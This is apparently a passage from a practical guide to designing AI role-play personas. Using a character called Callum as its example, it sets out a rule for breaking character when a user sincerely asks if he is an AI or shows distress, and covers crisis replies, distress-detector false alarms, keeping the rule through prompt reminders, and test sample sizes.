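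A builder can often avoid the conflict, because sounding human and claiming to be human are separate choices. Olteanu and colleagues (2026), who call systems built to imitate people "AI automatons", also separate the design choices in such systems. Callum can text in lowercase, get annoyed and know nothing about boilers under a label that says "AI character", and the label takes very little away from the persona. But it doesn't protect people outside the chat, such as a real ex-flatmate if Callum were modelled on one.

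### An exit rule for Callum

This constructed rule would go at the end of Callum's prompt:

> Step out of character if your flatmate sincerely asks whether you're an AI or a real person, seems to be in real distress or danger, or asks you to stop. Jokes and lines in a story don't count. If you can't tell, ask them plainly. When you step out, start with "Out of character:" and write in full sentences. Drop all of Callum's habits, including his short texts, tiredness and lack of questions. Tell the truth about being an AI. If they're in trouble, deal with that first. If they only asked whether you're an AI, be Callum again once they carry on chatting. After distress, stay out of character until they're safe and ask for him back.

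Three messages show how it should work:

| The flatmate writes | A suitable reply |
|---|---|
| "you never sleep. are you a robot lol" | "beep boop. going to bed" |
| "no seriously, is there a person there?" | "Out of character: no, I'm an AI playing Callum. No person is writing these texts. We can carry on with him or stop here." |
| "cant do this anymore. dont want to be alive" | "Out of character: I'm an AI, and I'm taking what you said seriously. I'm so sorry it's this bad. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight? If you might act on it, ring 999 now. Samaritans are on 116 123, day and night. Is there someone who can be with you?" |

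The first reply stays in character without denying anything. The numbers in the last one are British, so the program should supply the right ones for the user's country.

The last reply also contains two questions, so the program's check for unwanted questions could reject it or cut the final one, about who can be with the flatmate. Any reply that begins with "Out of character:" should skip that check and any length limit.

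A separate detector can catch distress that the model misses, but it will raise many false alarms. Suppose that one message in 1,000 calls for breaking character, and that the detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 real cases and flag 999 harmless ones, so more than nine alarms in ten would be false. If each alarm set off the full crisis message, the flatmate would soon learn to ignore it. When the signs are unclear, a plain "are you ok? i mean it" is much less disruptive, and the full message can follow if the answer is worrying.

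A fine-tuned model may be unable to follow a rule to drop the persona, because a model trained to avoid the assistant's role may not be able to return to it reliably. In that case the program has to send the conversation to an ordinary chat model. OpenAI did something similar in ChatGPT in 2025, when it routed sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models that handled them better.

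### Keeping the rule as long as the persona

The exit rule is usually in the same prompt as the persona, but the persona can last longer because the history is full of examples of how Callum talks and probably has none of him stepping out of character. If the harness lost his prompt, as Paul's harness did, he might keep his voice but lose the only instruction to drop the persona.

Attempts to maintain the persona can make this worse. A reminder containing only "stay in character" reinforces the Callum persona but omits the exception. On Claude, a badly worded reminder sent as a system message could even override the exit rule. Every reinjection and reminder should therefore include the rule, at least in a short form such as "stay Callum unless the exit rule applies". Like the persona's description, the rule should stay out of any text that the harness summarises.

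The program should also keep the out-of-character reply in the conversation history. If it deletes the reply, Callum may later claim to be human to someone who has already been told he isn't, or joke with someone who was in danger an hour ago. But if the reply stays, the model may imitate the assistant's manner in it. Restating the full persona, including its exit rule, just before Callum's first text back in character should help prevent this.

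The tests for restarts and summaries need two more messages, a sincere question about AI and a sign of real distress, each sent in a separate copy of a long in-character conversation. The 60 attempts without a failure suggested for those tests are enough to check that a persona keeps texting in lowercase, but not that the model drops the persona for a suicidal user. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, since 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. The wording needs to vary between attempts because few people in trouble will describe it the way the tester did.
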